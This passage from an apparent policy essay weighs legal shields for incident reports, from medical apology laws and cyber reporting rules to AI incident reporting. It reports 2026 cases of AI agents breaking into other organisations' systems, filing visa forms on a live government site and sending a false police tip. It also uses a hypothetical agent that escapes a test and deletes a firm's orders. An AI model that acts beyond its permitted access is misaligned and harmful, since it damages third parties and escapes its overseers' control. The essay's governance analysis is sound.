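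Four Massachusetts hospitals provide a better test. *Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason for Optimism About Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (Mello, Kachalia, Roche and colleagues, 2017) reports on their cases from 2013 to 2015. In 91 per cent of cases, the injury did not meet the criteria for compensation. The median payment in the rest was $75,000, and only 5 per cent of all cases led to a claim or lawsuit.

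Kachalia, Sands, Van Niel and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs*, then compared the four hospitals with similar ones that had no programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs were better at some of the four, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital's liability record got worse. These results are much less dramatic than Michigan's but stronger evidence that hospitals can be candid without paying more.

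The payment may explain why these programmes avoid the rise in lawsuits that some researchers found after apology laws. In the earlier invented example, the patient who learned of the wrong dose only from her doctor's apology stood to gain 10,000 dollars by suing, after costs. If the hospital offers her 20,000 dollars with the apology, she does better by accepting. But she receives much less than the 50,000 dollars a court would award her on average, so a fall in lawsuits does not prove that patients get fair compensation.

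Researchers cannot isolate the effect of the apology in either programme, because the hospitals also introduced investigations, explanations and payments. To do so, they would need to compare hospitals that offer all three, some with an apology and some without.

### Cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) protects the reports companies submit. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

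A company's report will be inadmissible in court and in regulatory proceedings, and the other side cannot demand it during discovery. Beyond the report itself, the same protection covers only drafts and other documents that the company creates solely to prepare it, so customers suing over a data breach could still obtain the company's server logs and internal emails. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report, but they can sue over the breach itself.

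The Act also limits regulators' ability to base enforcement solely on what a company reports to CISA. A company that does not report has less protection, because CISA can subpoena the information and may pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors.

CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. Companies have no duty to report until the final rules take effect, so the proposal alone provides no evidence of whether these protections make them more candid.

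### Employees and companies

NASA's system and the Danish law mainly protect individuals, while the railway law and CIRCIA protect companies. The patient-safety law protects both. The case for protecting an employee is stronger, because she may be the only person who knows about her mistake and could lose her licence or job by reporting it. Protecting her from punishment also takes little from an injured person, who can usually still sue her employer.

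Legal protection for a company's report withholds evidence from people seeking compensation from that company. They may be able to reconstruct the events from other records, but doing so takes time and money. The company can argue that without protection, its lawyers would remove anything useful from the report. A duty to report does not prevent this, because a company can meet a deadline with a vague account.

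The moral argument for just culture also applies less well to companies. Punishing an air traffic controller for a momentary slip may not prevent the next one, because she did not choose to make it. A company chooses its staffing, training and equipment, and the prospect of paying damages can change those choices.

Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding companies accountable, because the threat of penalties discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. Aviation partly does this, since NASA collects reports for learning while the FAA enforces the rules. But the increases in reporting in the United States and Denmark came largely from individual pilots and controllers, so the increases are weak evidence that companies facing large damages claims would also report more.

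## Proposals to protect candid reports of AI incidents

In 2026, several AI developers' models interfered with other organisations' computer systems. American law mostly left the developers to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell and when.

### The disclosures of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. It thought the intruder was an autonomous AI agent but did not know which model the agent used. Five days later, according to *The Courtesy Regime* by harmoniousdiscourse, OpenAI said the agent was its own. OpenAI also notified the European Union's AI Office, published a report and allowed an outside investigation.

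According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI was slower in Australia, where it waited a month before telling the government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

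In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

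Fear of lawsuits may explain some of these delays, but the cases can't show that it does. Most of the Philadelphia delay came before Anthropic had noticed the tip, and legal protection can't make a company report something it doesn't know about. In Australia, OpenAI was waiting to finish its internal investigation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI came forward after the victim had gone public, when it might not have been able to stay silent for long. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that AI firms disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had found them, and incidents that nobody found are missing from the sample.

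It isn't clear how much legal risk the developers faced. Fischer and Presta argue that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack someone, because the main US computer crime statute requires proof of intentional access. But Merken and Scarcella (2026) write in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that prosecutors could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct, and that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for concealing known dangers. An injured company could also sue for negligence, which does not require intent.

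### What developers must report

No general federal law requires American developers to report dangerous model behaviour. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. An incident involving an AI agent that files visa forms might not fall under either rule.

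California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, set a 72-hour deadline and define an incident in essentially the same way. The definition is narrow and covers a loss of control over a model, for example, only if someone is killed or injured. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it, and California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not.

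The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, so it may not cover the Hugging Face breach either. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

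The Act's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, developers who sign it must submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must set out the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, which is much the same information a lawyer for someone injured in the incident would want.

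These laws offer little protection in return. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the AI Act puts officials under a duty of confidentiality. Both rules make it harder for journalists and competitors to obtain a report, but neither makes the report inadmissible in a lawsuit.

A reporting rule can also state that making a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this protection is much weaker than an apology law. It stops a plaintiff's lawyer from arguing that the developer conceded fault merely by filing, but it doesn't keep the report's contents from the jury, because a party's own statements are usually admissible whether or not they admit anything. If the report describes a safety failure, the lawyer can read the description to the jury and let them decide whether the developer was careless.

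### One report under each protection

Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes from a test and deletes a week of orders at a small logistics company. The developer writes to a regulator: "We regret the harm. Our access controls were misconfigured. Staff had known since June."

To win damages for negligence, the logistics company must show that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss. The first sentence proves almost nothing, and the second describes the failure. The third hurts the developer's case most, because it suggests that the developer knew about the problem for months without fixing it.

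| Protection, if extended to AI incident reports | Sentences usable to prove fault | Effect on the rest of the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Partial apology law | Second and third | None |
| Full apology law with Arizona's wording | Probably second and third, which state facts without accepting responsibility | None |
| Apology law with Hong Kong's wording | None, unless a judge finds an exceptional case | None |
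| Privilege | None | The company can't obtain the report, but can demand logs and emails kept for other purposes |
| Regulatory safe harbour | All three | None, since only the regulator's penalty changes |
| Immunity from suit | None needed, because the claim fails | The company recovers nothing |

In every case but the last, the logistics company could still prove the developer's negligence from other evidence. It could demand the access settings, the engineers' messages from June and testimony under oath. Under an apology law it could also obtain the report and learn from it which messages to ask for, whereas under a privilege it might never find out that the messages from June were relevant.

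Existing apology laws would rarely apply to AI incident reports, because most cover only medical care. Neither the text of the main federal immunity bill nor the published summary of the leading safe-harbour proposal mentions apology laws, so the comparison between them and these proposals is an analogy.

### Safe harbours

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. Its other recommendations would mostly extend developers' duties, requiring them to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. GovAI therefore treats safe harbours as an addition to compulsory reporting.

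The conditions attached to a safe harbour could discourage full disclosure. Aviation's waiver of penalties covers only inadvertent violations. If AI regulators copied that condition, the developer in the example could lose its protection by admitting that staff had known since June, so it would have a reason to report the misconfiguration but leave out the date. A regulator could reduce this problem by waiving the penalty for the original mistake and keeping a smaller one for the delay. The developer would still face a penalty if it disclosed the date, but a smaller one than if the regulator discovered the date on its own.

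The White House has also moved towards a safe harbour, though mainly for a different group of companies. In October the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they would not tolerate late notice, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report incidents, but that no new laws or rules were discussed at the first formal meeting.

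At its November meeting, the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) reports the resulting advice that federal agencies give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report security weaknesses and incidents in good faith. The advice concerns companies affected by AI-driven attacks. In the example, it would help the logistics company if its own defences had been poor, but not the developer whose agent attacked it. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* presents the advice as covering AI companies' own incidents, but Reuters describes reporting standards for AI developers as separate work.

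In a later account, the 12 months are a deadline for agencies to act, not the length of the protection. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, relays a Bloomberg story of 7 December about a planned presidential memorandum. It would direct agencies to review their policies so that they can limit the liability of people and companies who voluntarily report security problems, including those the law does not require them to disclose. Companies would still be responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

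This wording might cover a developer that reports a break-in by its own agent. It fits the visa forms less well, since the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. In either case, a memorandum can direct federal agencies, but it can't stop the logistics company from suing.

An earlier proposal would go further. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". On a narrow reading, nobody could sue the developer for filing the report, even if it revealed a customer's confidential information. A broader reading would also stop the logistics company from using the report as evidence. Only the narrow reading leaves the logistics company's case intact, so a legislature that adopted the idea would need to specify which reading it intended.

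### Immunity from suit

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), in June 2025. The bill would give AI developers immunity for errors their product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer must publish documents describing how it tested the model and intends it to behave, and must explain the product's known limitations and failure modes to professional users. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

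The Act rewards developers for what they disclose before an accident, but not for reporting candidly afterward. It would not apply to the logistics company, because no professional was using the agent to serve a client. Suppose instead that an accountant used the developer's product to prepare a client's tax return, and an error cost the client $80,000. If the developer had met the Act's conditions, the client could not recover the money from the developer, even with a written admission of the error.

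The result could depend on when the developer discovered the failure. A developer that finds a new and serious failure mode has 30 days to update its documentation. If it misses the deadline and the missing warning causes a later harm, it loses immunity for that harm. The statement "Staff had known since June" could therefore decide the client's case, since a warning in July might have led the accountant to check the return. But the client would have to prove what the developer's staff knew in June, and the Act does not require the developer to disclose that to anyone after the accident.

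### The case against a shield

Withholding a report from court could harm the victims of AI incidents more than an apology law harms patients, because those victims may have less other evidence. A patient knows who treated her and can usually get her medical chart. Hugging Face's security team caught the intruder but couldn't tell which model it was dealing with until OpenAI came forward. GovAI has called for more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, which would help with this problem. The developer also holds the records of what its agent did, the settings of the test environment and the messages between its engineers.

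Other evidence may exist but cost too much to obtain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logistics company lost $200,000. Proving its case might cost $50,000 if it can use the developer's report. If it can't, it may need to pay experts $250,000 to reconstruct the failure from millions of log entries. Its claim would be just as strong but no longer worth bringing. A large customer could afford the experts, so the shield would mostly hurt small victims.

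Opponents can also argue that governments don't need to protect candid reports, because they can require developers to report incidents, check the reports against developers' records, and penalise omissions. The AI Office has already opened an investigation after judging OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing a proposed framework for advanced AI, describes liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop. On this view, legal protection removes a reason for developers to prevent incidents, and the state gains only information it could have obtained anyway.

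The disclosures of 2026 give this argument some support, because developers published reports and admitted mistakes without any special protection. A report that carries legal risk may also be more believable than a protected one, for the same reason that an unprotected apology can be a better signal of sincerity. However, many of the disclosures were late, so they do not show that unprotected reporting is prompt or complete.

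### Narrower shields

Supporters of a shield can reply that a duty to report doesn't produce a useful report. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but the office found the disclosure inadequate. An investigation can fill the gaps, but it takes time and skilled staff, and investigators must first know that something happened. Under the current American definitions, most of the 2026 incidents would never have reached them.

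Reports of near misses are the hardest to compel, because there may be no victim to complain. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the leading developers, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better and that overly broad mandatory rules could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would bear the burden of a wider reporting duty. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. Federal guidance of October 2026 sets up channels for companies to share them voluntarily.

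A near miss hurts nobody, but a report of one can become evidence if an accident follows. Suppose the developer in the example had reported its misconfigured controls in June, when an agent almost escaped, and then failed to fix them. After the September accident, the June report would be the best proof that the developer knew about them. A law protecting near-miss reports would therefore need an exception for a later accident with the same cause. That exception would make companies somewhat less willing to report, though they could avoid most of the risk by fixing the problem.

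A legislature can limit the harm to victims by protecting only the report and drafts written to prepare it, as the federal law on cyber incident reports does. The logistics company could still demand the access settings and the June messages, but this helps only if those records survive. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve, and the October guidance, which is voluntary, calls for tamper-resistant logs. A legislature could make both a condition of protection, so that a developer that deleted its logs would lose the protection for its report.

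The protection could also end when a developer contradicts its report under oath, as it does for doctors under the Massachusetts medical law. Under this rule, the jury would not hear "Staff had known since June" from the invented report unless the developer testified that nobody knew before September. The developer could decline to volunteer the date in court without losing the protection.

A rule against contradictions does not address a report that omitted June from the start. To prevent such omissions, legal protection would have to depend on a complete account, and someone would have to check that it was complete. An independent investigator with access to preserved messages could do so without the logistics company paying for the search. The company could not use the developer's own statements as evidence, but if the investigator's factual findings were admissible, as they are after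 American air accidents, it could still show the jury what the developer's staff knew and when.
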